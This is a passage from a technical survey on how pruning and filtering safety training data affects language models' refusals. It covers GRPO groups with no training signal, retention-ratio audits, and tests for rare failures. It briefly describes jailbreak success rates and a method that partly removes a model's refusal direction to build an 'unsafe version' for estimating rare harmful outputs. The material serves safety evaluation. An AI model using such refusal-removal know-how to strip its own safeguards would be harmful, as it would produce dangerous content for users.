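An experiment in *SafeChain* suggests that the responses used in training can greatly affect safety. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 40,000 surviving instructions, once with the original answers and once with answers from GPT-3.5. The share of safe responses to WildJailbreak prompts rose from 49.6% before training to 61.2% with the original answers and 96.8% with GPT-3.5's, so losing 10,000 instructions evidently did not prevent a high average. But the GPT-3.5 answers lowered the model's score on one coding test from 39.3% to 14.5%. Neither version trained on the missing instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would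 have helped with unusual attacks.

### When every response in a group fails

In reinforcement learning, a prompt can stay in the dataset and still teach the model nothing, because a response's weight depends on how its score compares with the group's average. Suppose that the model writes eight responses to the request for a note to obtain a neighbor's bank card and PIN, and that a checker gives 1 to each refusal and 0 to each harmful note:

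| Refusals among eight responses | Average score | Weight of each refusal | Weight of each harmful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no refusals | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no harmful notes |

If one of the eight responses is a refusal and the rest are harmful notes, training makes refusing more likely and the harmful notes less likely. But if all eight are harmful notes, every weight is zero, just as when the model refuses all eight times. The scores then don't change the model, even though it failed every time.

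Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of this method, also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of a training step on a prompt is then proportional to

√(k(G − k)) / G,

where k of the G responses succeed. For groups of eight, this is 0 with no successes, 0.33 with one and 0.5 with four. A prompt therefore has the most influence when the model succeeds about half the time.

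If the chance of success is p, all G responses fail with probability (1 − p)^G, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) sets out. The table shows how often this happens:

| Chance of a safe response | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups help with moderately hard prompts but do much less for the hardest. In an extreme example from *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered only 0.08% of school mathematics questions correctly. At that rate, only about 40 of 6,400 groups would contain both right and wrong answers, which the model needs in order to learn from a group. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3% and the share of these mixed groups to 80%.

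### Skipping the groups without a signal

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling, which generates a group of 16 responses to each prompt, discards the groups in which all succeed or all fail, and continues with other prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 42 to 50.

Skipping a group loses little by itself, because its scores would have contributed nothing to the update. The prompt also stays in the dataset and can return after the model has improved, so dynamic sampling is less drastic than pruning before training. But a prompt that the model fails every time it comes up never contributes to an update. The batches fill up with prompts that the model sometimes gets right, so training concentrates on those.

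*DSPO* (2025) also keeps only mixed groups when training agents that search for information. Before generating any responses, *LEEPS* (2026) chooses prompts that are likely to produce mixed groups. It also tries prompts whose usefulness is uncertain, which gives difficult prompts some chance of being selected.

When a hard prompt occasionally produces a success, dynamic sampling strengthens the penalty for failures much more than the reward for successes, according to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026). If 1% of responses succeed and each group has eight responses, only about 7% of failures share a group with a success. Dynamic sampling drops the rest, so the average penalty per remaining failure is about 15 times as high. The model therefore learns mainly to avoid the wrong responses it has already produced. For a harmful request, that could mean switching to a refusal or to a different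 harmful answer.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) is more critical of dynamic sampling in general, arguing that discarding groups can bias training toward inferior answers and that the additional sampling substantially increases computation.

### Getting a signal from failed prompts

A developer could keep sampling responses to the same prompt until at least one succeeds and one fails. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes about 10 responses on average when 10% succeed. At 1%, it would take about 100.

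Reusing an earlier correct response takes less compute. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one response in an all-wrong group with a past correct response to the same prompt, if there is one. This helps with prompts the model used to answer correctly, but not with those it has always failed.

Other methods add a training signal that does not depend on differences in score. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared four of them on small Qwen models. The two that used no outside help performed about as well as the baseline. The two that trained on answers from a stronger model did better on tasks with images but worse on text and video.

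A related problem arises when developers train on several kinds of task at once. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), earlier research on a method called MT-GRPO found that the share of groups that gave no training signal varied drastically between tasks, and that rebalancing the training substantially improved performance on the worst task. The same could apply to safety categories, since a rare kind of request may lose most of its groups while common ones lose few.

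These studies mostly concern problems with a correct answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to harmful prompts. They expected many difficult prompts to always produce unsafe responses, so during training they added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. This created the opposite risk that all eight responses would be perfect refusals, again leaving GRPO nothing to compare.

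They also used graded scores, which can provide a signal even when no response is fully safe. If seven responses give complete harmful instructions and one gives only part of them, the partial answer scores higher and training favors it.

In the final test, without the added system prompt, the unsafe response rate was 15.4% before GRPO and 15.2% after. Groups with identical scores may explain the lack of progress, but Latif and colleagues did not report how common such groups were. Lee and colleagues had more success using GRPO with a different safety score on a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, lowering their combined measure of harmful responses and over-refusal from 48.2% to 37.0%. Neither study reports which kinds of harmful prompts produced no training signal, or whether the model stayed worse on them.

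### Filters that require agreement

Developers may also discard examples when their sources disagree about the right response. *Think in Safety* (2025) uses such a filter on training data for models that reason about images and text. A language model compares the written reasoning in each example with a reference answer, and the filter discards the example if only one of them refuses.

A mismatch between a response's reasoning and its answer can be a real error, and training on it could teach a model to recognize a danger and then ignore it. But mismatches are also more likely when it is hard to decide whether to refuse. Correcting the reasoning or the answer, instead of discarding the example, would keep the request in the data.

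A similar trade-off arises when a pipeline keeps only the examples on which several judges agree. Suppose that three judges make independent mistakes, and that each is right about 98% of clear requests and 70% of borderline ones. Requiring all three to agree would keep 94% of the clear requests but only 37% of the borderline ones. Of the borderline requests that remain, 93% would have the right label, compared with 78% under a majority vote. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller.

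Even capable automatic judges can disagree often. Latif and colleagues report results from two such judges on Claude Opus 4.8's responses to 440 harmful requests. One classified 5.5% of the responses as unsafe, while the other classified 23.2% as fulfilling the request. If both scored the same responses, they disagreed on at least 17.7% of them. The judges follow different rules, so neither is necessarily wrong when they disagree, but a filter that required agreement would drop all of those responses.

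Disagreement can also help developers find examples worth keeping, as it did for Kazemi Rad and colleagues' guard model.

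## Checking the data before training

A developer can check what a pruning rule has removed before paying for a training run. The audit has six steps:

1. Label every example in the full dataset by type of harm, form of request, language and correct response.
2. Score the examples.
3. Apply the cut and keep a record of everything it removes.
4. Compare how much of each category survived.
5. Read a sample of the removed examples.
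6. Restore or replace the ones that should have stayed, then count again.

The same steps work for pipelines that lose prompts by accident, with the pipeline's check in place of the score.

### Labeling the examples

The question about fever syrup might get the labels "medication risk, direct question, Filipino, answer with a warning". The moon-theft role-play might get "no harm, role-play, English, play along". The last label separates harmless requests from real attacks, which may have the same form and language.

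Counting examples by one label at a time can hide a loss. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a filter on handwritten digits in two classes, each with a common color and a rare one. The filter removed the rare colors more often. Because the two classes mirror each other, a count by class alone would have looked roughly even. Developers should also count combinations of labels, such as role-play in Filipino.

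A language model can do most of the labeling, but it should see the prompt without the response. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) examines 481 preference pairs whose labels depend on how a model classifies the prompt. When the model saw each prompt together with a response, it assigned the prompt different attributes depending on the response in 291 pairs. The labels also depended on which model was used. Of the 465 pairs that received a label, 56 got a different label or none when a second model classified the prompts, and 69 did with a third.

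Small categories are the most sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose 60 of 100,000 examples belong to a category, and the labeler wrongly adds 0.1% of the rest. The category then contains about 100 false members and at most 60 real ones, so its survival rate mostly measures how often other kinds of request survive pruning. People should check the labels in any small category before relying on its count.

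### The retention ratio

The retention ratio compares a category's survival with that of the whole dataset:

retention ratio = (share of the category kept) / (share of the dataset kept).

Suppose a developer cuts 100,000 examples in half, and a category of 60 keeps 12. Its ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A random cut would keep about 30 of the 60, with a standard deviation of

√(n f (1 − f)) = √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.9,

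where n is the size of the category and f is the share of the dataset kept. The shortfall of 18 is about 4.6 standard deviations. A random cut would leave 12 or fewer examples less than twice in a million tries, so the rule almost certainly treated these examples differently.

The examples may still have been dropped for reasons unrelated to the category. Developers often make safety data by rewriting a few seed prompts, and variants of one prompt tend to get similar scores. If the 60 examples were 12 variants each of five seeds, the rule might have kept all the variants of one seed and dropped the rest. If each seed had a 50% chance of being kept, one or none would remain 19% of the time. The developer has lost the examples either way, but in this case the count is only weak evidence that the score disfavors the category.

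*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports removal rates for each part of Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 training examples. The paper's filter removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. For comparison, a language model judge removed the 20% it rated least safe. The retention ratios below are calculated from the paper's figures.

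| Part of Tulu 3 | Removed by gradient | Ratio | Removed by judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 39.4% | 0.76 | 32.8% | 0.84 |
| WildGuardMix | 41.0% | 0.74 | 44.3% | 0.70 |
| Hard-coded examples | 54.2% | 0.57 | 87.5% | 0.16 |
| NuminaMath | 7.9% | 1.15 | 15.4% | 1.06 |

The gradient filter removed about twice as much of the two safety collections, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, as a random cut would have, yet their ratios are still around 0.75. When a filter removes only a small part of the dataset, the ratio stays fairly close to 1 even for a category that has lost far more than its share, so an audit should also list removal rates.

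An earlier audit of pretraining data shows the same problem. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested which mentions of people seven filters removed from web text. A list of offensive words removed 4.2% of sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men, although the survival rates, 95.8% and 97.7%, look almost the same. Two text-quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women, so one filter's results are little help in predicting another's.

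Two scores computed from the same measurements can favor different categories. In *Support or Magnitude?*, Le (2026) recorded which parts of a model contributed to its predictions on each example, then computed two scores from that record. One score selected examples about tables at 3.05 times their share of the data, while the other selected general tasks at 2.29 times theirs. A developer who changes the score, the scoring model or the threshold therefore has to repeat the count.

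A low ratio also does not prove that the trained model will be less safe. One type of attack succeeded 37% of the time against a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Reddy and colleagues' filtered data, compared with 52% after a random cut of the same size. The filter had kept more than half of each safety collection and removed many ordinary examples that may have weakened refusals.

### Small categories and many categories

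A category with only three examples gives almost no information about the pruning rule, because removing half the data at random would remove all three one time in eight. The category would need at least five examples, all of them removed, for chance to be an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard (1/2⁵ is about 3%).

Testing many categories further increases the number of examples each one needs. With 200 categories and a 5% significance threshold, about 10 would look suspicious even after a random cut. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025%. A category then needs at least 12 examples for even a complete loss to be significant.

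The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. As *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes it, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p_(k) ≤ (k / m) α,

and flags the first k categories. Here α is the share of flags that the auditor is willing to have wrong, on average. With 200 categories and α = 10%, the limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.000002, 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0030, and all later ones are also above their limits, the auditor flags three categories.

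*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that this weaker standard suits flagging because a false alarm does less damage than a false assurance. That applies here too, since a false alarm takes an hour or so of reading to check, while a missed category may mean the model loses a behavior. The paper also flags only differences larger than a set tolerance. Without a tolerance, large categories would trigger alarms over trivial losses. A category of 5,000 that keeps 2,375 examples instead of the expected 2,500 is more than three standard deviations short, but its ratio is 0.95.

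The guarantee in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* is for groups that do not overlap, but some examples belong to both "Filipino" and "role-play". A developer can account for the overlap by making 1,000 random cuts of the same size and running the same audit on each. This shows how many flags chance alone produces with the real labels, and it requires no training.

Statistical tests can show only whether the pruning rule disfavors a category. If pruning removes all three examples of a type of request, the model will not train on any, whether the rule disfavored them or they were lost by chance. Small categories therefore need protection that doesn't depend on a test.

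A minimum count protects rare categories better than a percentage. Sorscher and colleagues could guarantee each ImageNet class a percentage because that still left hundreds of images. A 25% guarantee would keep 15 examples in a category of 60, but in a category of three it comes to 0.75 of an example, which might round to one or none. The rule "keep 30, or all of them if there are fewer" would keep 30 examples in the larger category and all three in the smaller one. With this rule, 100 categories with fewer than 30 examples each would take up less than 6% of a pruned set of 50,000. The number 30 is only an illustration, because no experiment covered here establishes the right minimum.

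### A published set of diagnostics

Kazemi Rad and colleagues published unusually detailed diagnostics for the data behind their guard model, AdaGuard. Pruning removes whole messages or some of the policies paired with them. After each round, the software compares the data with target distributions in four ways:

- the share of policies that each message violates
- the share of each message's policies that are difficult to judge
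- the gap in difficulty between violations and non-violations
- all of these within each policy category

Pruning continues until every measure is within its tolerance or a round changes nothing. The third check would also be useful for refusal data. If correct refusals generally rank as harder than correct helpful answers, a rule that keeps easy examples will remove refusals faster in many categories at once.

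Pruning cut the reinforcement learning data from about 7,500 messages to 3,500, and the average number of policies per message from about 15 to 6.3. Charts show that the share of difficult items in the categories ended up close to the target, but a category with 3 difficult items out of 10 matches a 30% target as well as one with 300 out of 1,000. The paper gives the number of categories in each training set (112 in the first stage and 100 in the second), but not how many items each category lost. Retention ratios and minimum counts would provide that information.

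The published figures are another reason to audit the final file rather than rely on the settings. The target for violations was 30% in both stages, but the finished training sets averaged 16.4% and 18.0%. The paper's appendix also gives higher difficulty targets (17.5% and 30%) than its main text.

### Categories that nobody labeled

The audit so far can find losses only in categories that someone thought to label. If the charcoal questions are part of a large category such as "household advice", pruning could remove all of them while the category as a whole survives at a normal rate, and the audit would miss the loss.

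One remedy is to compare the words in the removed and retained examples. Reddy and colleagues did this for single words and two-word phrases. They analyzed prompts and responses separately, one part of the dataset at a time, and adjusted for how common each word was overall so that ordinary words would not dominate the list. In NuminaMath, the words most typical of removed examples came from Python error messages, a category nobody had defined beforehand. These messages were 1.71 times as common in removed examples as in retained ones. On safety data, the method might flag words such as "charcoal" or "syrup", though a word that occurs only three times will rarely stand out.

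Simple properties of the text, such as response length, are also worth checking. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compares ways of choosing 10% of a pool of preference pairs. The preferred response was the shorter one in 40.3% of the full pool and 39.9% of a random selection, but in 80.6% of the pairs chosen using TracIn. Refusals are often shorter than the answers they replace, so a shift in length could mean the balance between refusing and complying has changed.

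Automatic grouping can stand in for missing labels. *FairJudge* (2026) clusters preference data by text similarity, then samples across every combination of cluster, difficulty and preferred answer. A developer could calculate retention ratios for such clusters. But clusters tend to follow topic, so a request for a cheerful note to get a neighbor's PIN could be grouped with requests for birthday invitations.

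### Selecting by a model's internal features

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced categories with features found inside a language model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable idea. For example, one feature responds to biological weapons and another to punctuation.

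To find the features related to safety, the researchers compared how often each one was active in safety prompts and in ordinary instructions:

score = log [p_s / (1 − p_s)] − log [p_g / (1 − p_g)],

where p_s is the share of safety prompts that activate the feature and p_g is the share of general prompts that do. They treated every feature with a positive score as safety-related. The formula favors relative differences, which helps rare features. One that is active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones scores 3.0, while one active in 60% and 50% scores only 0.4.

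They then selected 1,200 of the roughly 19,000 prompts in TRIDENT-Edge, a safety dataset, one at a time, always adding the prompt that activated the most new safety features per word. Counting features per word kept the method from favoring long prompts, which activate more features. The selected prompts covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had separately labeled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 prompts chosen at random.

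The other 1,200 of the 2,400 examples are harmless prompts that look dangerous. A model rewrote milder prompts until a safety classifier flagged them but a judge model still rated them harmless. One of the resulting prompts is a question about how to follow a public official's upcoming appearances to voice disapproval at each one.

The next table compares the full set with random sets of the same size. It gives the average unsafe rate on six tests and the average over-refusal rate on five, in percent.

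| Training data (2,400 examples) | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' set | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| Random, TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3 | 52.0 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| Random, WildJailbreak | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |

Training on Li and colleagues' set led to roughly half as much over-refusal as training on the random TRIDENT-Edge examples, but it made each model less safe on five of the six tests. On direct harmful requests from the S-Eval benchmark, the Llama model's unsafe rate was 7.6% with the new set and 1.8% with TRIDENT-Edge. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection method, because TRIDENT-Edge contains only safety data, while half of the new set teaches the model to answer. WildJailbreak contains both kinds of data, and the new set beat it on both averages, but WildJailbreak's prompts come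 from a different source.

A fairer test drew 1,200 examples from a single safety dataset, TRIDENT-Core, in several ways. These are unsafe rates, in percent, on two benchmarks:

| Selection | S-Eval: direct | S-Eval: jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench: direct | SALAD-Bench: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.0 | 24.3 | 3.5 | 19.7 |
| Fewest features | 6.8 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 21.8 |
| Most new features per word | 6.4 | 17.3 | 2.2 | 10.0 |

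Feature coverage clearly helped against jailbreaks. On direct requests it made little difference, since even the selection with the fewest features did better than a random one. The researchers did not report results for rare kinds of harm, or over-refusal for these selections.

A developer could use the same features to audit a pruned dataset. They would list the safety features that are active in at least one example of the full dataset, then check which of those are missing from the pruned one. At the reported speed of 10.7 milliseconds per prompt, processing 100,000 prompts would take about 18 minutes on one GPU.

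This check also has gaps. It counts a feature as covered after one prompt, even if training needs more. Some of the features Li and colleagues selected, such as one for roles in academic research, had little to do with safety. The check may also miss rare requests that combine ordinary ideas. For example, a dataset could cover the features for children, medicine and colds without including an example about two products that contain the same drug. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a small set may cover some extreme scenarios poorly.

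### Reading what was removed

Counts show where examples were removed, but someone has to read the removed examples to find out whether they were worth keeping. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways to clean preference data. They read 50 pairs that a majority of six reward models had marked as unreliable and 50 that this method had kept. Many of the marked pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Some of the marked pairs, however, had correct labels.

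A random sample of 50 removed examples is useful for judging the cut as a whole, but it will usually miss rare cases. In the earlier example, the rule removed 50,000 examples, including 48 from the category of 60. A random sample of 50 would have about a 5% chance of including any of those 48. Even if a reader found no mistakes in the sample, up to about 6% of the removed examples, or nearly 3,000, could still be mistakes. It is better to read everything removed from small or flagged categories and sample only the large ones.

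Reading examples can also show that a filter favors a kind of response the categories don't capture. Among the examples printed by Reddy and colleagues, the filter removed a one-sentence refusal to help share illegal pornography but kept a refusal to help with dogfighting that also suggested legal activities with dogs. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but a reader who saw more like them could add "refusal with an alternative" as a label and count the examples that fit it.

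### Repairing the pruned set

Suppose a reader checks the 48 examples that pruning removed from the 60-example category and finds that 36 are correct and 12 have wrong labels. The 12 examples that pruning kept are all correct. The table compares several repairs, counting an example at half weight as half an example.

| Repair | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 0% |
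| Quota of 30, filled at random | 25.5 | 4.5 | 15% |
| Protected list, keeping all 60 | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| All 60, restored ones at half weight | 30 | 6 | 17% |
| Restore only the correct ones | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| Restore all, with labels corrected | 60 | 0 | 0% |

A quota is easy to automate and limits how many errors return. The theory behind class quotas also favors filling them at random.

A protected list exempts every example in a category from pruning, including mislabeled ones. If the mislabeled pairs had gaps of −3 and the correct pairs had gaps of −1, as in the earlier five-pair example, the 20% that were mislabeled would have about a quarter of the category's initial influence on DPO training. In a category of refusals, using those labels would train the model to comply. Protection is therefore safest for examples that someone has already checked.

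A protected list also reflects its designers' priorities. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for 46 languages, reports that translated harmless examples had grown to 65.6% of the data and made the classifier miss more harmful prompts in English. The developers exempted the original English examples from trimming and kept at most eight examples per subcategory in each other language. This protected the language in which they mainly tested the classifier, but an unusual request in Filipino could be removed if its subcategory had more than eight examples.

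Down-weighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a number below 1. This reduces the harm from errors but weakens correct examples just as much, so the share of errors in the table falls only from 20% to 17%. Down-weighting makes the most sense when nobody has time to read the examples.

Relabeling can recover the most data, but it can also do the most damage. Yeh and Li compared removing suspect pairs with swapping their two responses. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a Llama model's average score from a separate reward model was 6.3 without cleaning. Removing the pairs that most of the six models had marked raised the score to 8.5, while swapping them lowered it to 3.2. When both responses are harmful, a swap only trains the model to prefer the other harmful one. Removing only the pairs that all six models had marked also lowered the score, to 3.3.

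When both responses to a rare prompt are bad, writing a new preferred response is better than removing the example, because it keeps the prompt in the data. A category with too few usable prompts needs new ones, preferably about different situations. Ten rewordings of the charcoal barbecue question would meet a minimum count of ten, but they would not teach the model about a gas camping stove in a tent.

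Repairs also change the rest of the dataset. If the pruned set has to stay at 50,000 examples, restoring 3,000 means removing 3,000 others, and those may come from a category that had passed the first count.

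## Testing the model after training

A model can still handle a type of request well after pruning removes most examples of that type, because the model learned the behavior earlier or can infer it from the remaining examples. Retention ratios show where damage is possible, but a developer has to train and test models to find out whether any occurred.

### Behaviors that survive without their examples

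In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. These included writing in bold, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they ranked about 25,000 demonstrations by how strongly each seemed to encourage it. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of demonstrations at random.

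For every behavior except refusal, targeted cuts generally worked no better than random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples used "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", but the model told users that their feelings were valid just as often when it was trained without the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible. Even training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviors. The researchers suspect that the model had learned them earlier, from data that included conversations with an assistant, and that fine-tuning only elicited them.

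Removing the training examples most associated with refusal weakened it. Refusal did not appear after training on coding problems alone, but it did when those examples were added to the coding data. Refusal may therefore depend more than most behaviors on having its own training examples. But the experiment removed all kinds of refusal together, so a model still trained on the common kinds might have generalized to the rare ones.

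### Training four versions

To separate the possible causes of a failure, a developer can train one model on each of four datasets:

- the full data
- the data pruned by difficulty
- a random subset of the same size
- the pruned data with the rare safety examples restored

| Comparison | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|
| Full data and random subset | Having less data |
| Random subset and pruned data | The pruning rule |
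| Pruned data and restored data | The loss of the rare examples |

The restored dataset should be the same size as the pruned one and contain the same number of refusals. Otherwise an improvement might come from extra refusals of any kind. The experiment that repaired the political refusal data could not rule this out. The developer can keep both numbers constant by removing one common refusal for every rare one restored.

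Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. The developer should draw a new random subset for each run, because a single draw might keep all the rare examples by chance. Recomputing the difficulty scores is also worthwhile if the budget allows, because they vary between runs.

The test needs harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them in every category, such as the paired prompts on either side of the political boundary. None should be a rewording of a training example. If an answer to the fever-syrup question leaves out the warning about the cold remedy, it should count as harmful.

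It also helps to check that each model still works as an assistant. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, fine-tuning largely failed, so it looked as if filtering had removed the habit of citing ethical theories. The model behaved as it had before fine-tuning on every other test too. A broken model can similarly have a low attack success rate because it answers nothing coherently.

### When the average looks fine

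Suppose that each of the four models answers 5,000 harmful prompts, and that 100 of them ask for help in getting someone's bank card and PIN. These made-up results count the harmful responses:

| Test prompts | Full data | Random half | Pruned half | Pruned half with rare examples restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 common requests | 98 (2.0%) | 118 (2.4%) | 83 (1.7%) | 85 (1.7%) |
| 100 bank card requests | 2 (2%) | 4 (4%) | 30 (30%) | 5 (5%) |
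| All 5,000 | 100 (2.0%) | 122 (2.4%) | 113 (2.3%) | 90 (1.8%) |

The pruned model is slightly safer on average than the model trained on a random half of the data, but it fails more than seven times as often on the bank card requests.

Something similar happened in a real experiment on factual knowledge. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as those mentioning both Warsaw and Poland. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net loss of about 100 facts. But the second model got 261 facts wrong that the first had gotten right, about 40% of the first model's correct answers. Many of these losses were offset by facts that only the second model got right, sometimes because a competing wrong answer had disappeared along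 with the deleted sentences. Each model was trained only once, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

Reporting the worst category avoids this problem but creates a smaller one. If a model's true failure rate is 2% in each of 50 categories and the developer tests 100 prompts per category, the worst category will usually have 5 or 6 failures by chance. The developer should test that category again with new prompts before concluding that pruning damaged it.

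### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model answers 300 independent prompts from one category without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

If the model shows no failures on about 300 prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts, but the approximation is too high when there are few prompts. With 20 prompts and no failures, it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 14%.

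Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. In the earlier example of a service that receives about 3,700 rare requests a day, it would mean about 37 failures a day.

Comparing two models takes more prompts. To detect a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

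prompts, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to the power.

| Failure rates | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 11,700 |

Reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between Gupta and colleagues' larger models (2.1% and 3.1%) would take about 4,000 prompts per model. Large losses take far fewer prompts to detect, and about 30 per model are enough to detect a jump from 2% to 30% roughly four times out of five.

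The formula assumes that each model gets its own prompts. Giving both models the same prompts can greatly reduce the number needed, because prompts that both models handle equally well cancel out. If one model fails on 2% of the prompts and the other fails on those same prompts plus another 2%, about 390 shared prompts are enough. Testing many categories increases the number needed. With 20 categories and the simplest correction for multiple tests, the 1,140 prompts become about 2,170 in each category.

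Rewordings of the same request are not independent tests. If 300 prompts cover 30 situations in ten wordings each, and the model handles all ten wordings of a situation alike, the developer has only 30 independent results. If the model never fails, the upper limit on its failure rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

Using more prompts also cannot remove the differences between training runs. In *Safety for Whom?*, refusal rates from two runs of the same recipe differed by up to about 4 percentage points. Suppose the failure rate in a category varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With three runs per dataset and 1,140 prompts per run, the difference in failure rate between two datasets has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a true difference of 2 points could easily go undetected. Unlimited prompts would lower the standard error only to 1.2 points, while ten runs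 per dataset would lower it to 0.7.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

A test with one answer per prompt can miss prompts that only occasionally produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this with 313 harmful prompts from StrongReject. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the prompts. When it answered each prompt 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

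Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference. This technique is called importance sampling. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is

(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i),

where x_1 to x_k are answers from the unsafe version, h is 1 if a judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of that answer under the original model and the unsafe version.

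Suppose a model agrees to write the note to the elderly neighbor once in 10,000 attempts, while its unsafe version does so once in ten. If every note is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, each one gets a weight of 0.001. In 500 attempts the unsafe version writes about 50 notes, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably write none in 500 attempts.

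To build the unsafe version, the researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusal and partly remove it. They can also mix the unsafe version's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Both methods keep the two models similar, so that a few answers don't get huge weights and make the estimate unstable. The researchers choose the settings by running a search on 10% of the prompts.

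The resulting estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. In the four-model experiment, this method would help most in categories with only a few good test prompts, where it could show that pruning had raised the failure rate on a prompt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. It gives no information about situations the test prompts leave out.

Even small changes in wording can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the prompts in 25 ways without trying to trick the tested models. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the Llama model's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Developers should therefore test several wordings of each situation, but they can't count each wording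 as an independent situation.

The estimates for individual prompts also help predict the worst case among new ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of prompts have a probability above 10% of getting a harmful response, a service that receives 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded prompts to accurately predict the worst cases among the rest. But all the prompts came from the same 309 questions, so this did not test new kinds of harm.

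### Limits of tail-risk estimates

The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. It is also hard to check at very low probabilities, because even 10,000 ordinary samples give only a rough estimate to compare it against. If 10 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that building the unsafe version requires examples of the failure, which may be hard to find. Their method changes the model's weights and does not need such examples. For events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. However, the events were particular words appearing in the output of small models, and a word's appearance is much easier to define than harmful advice.

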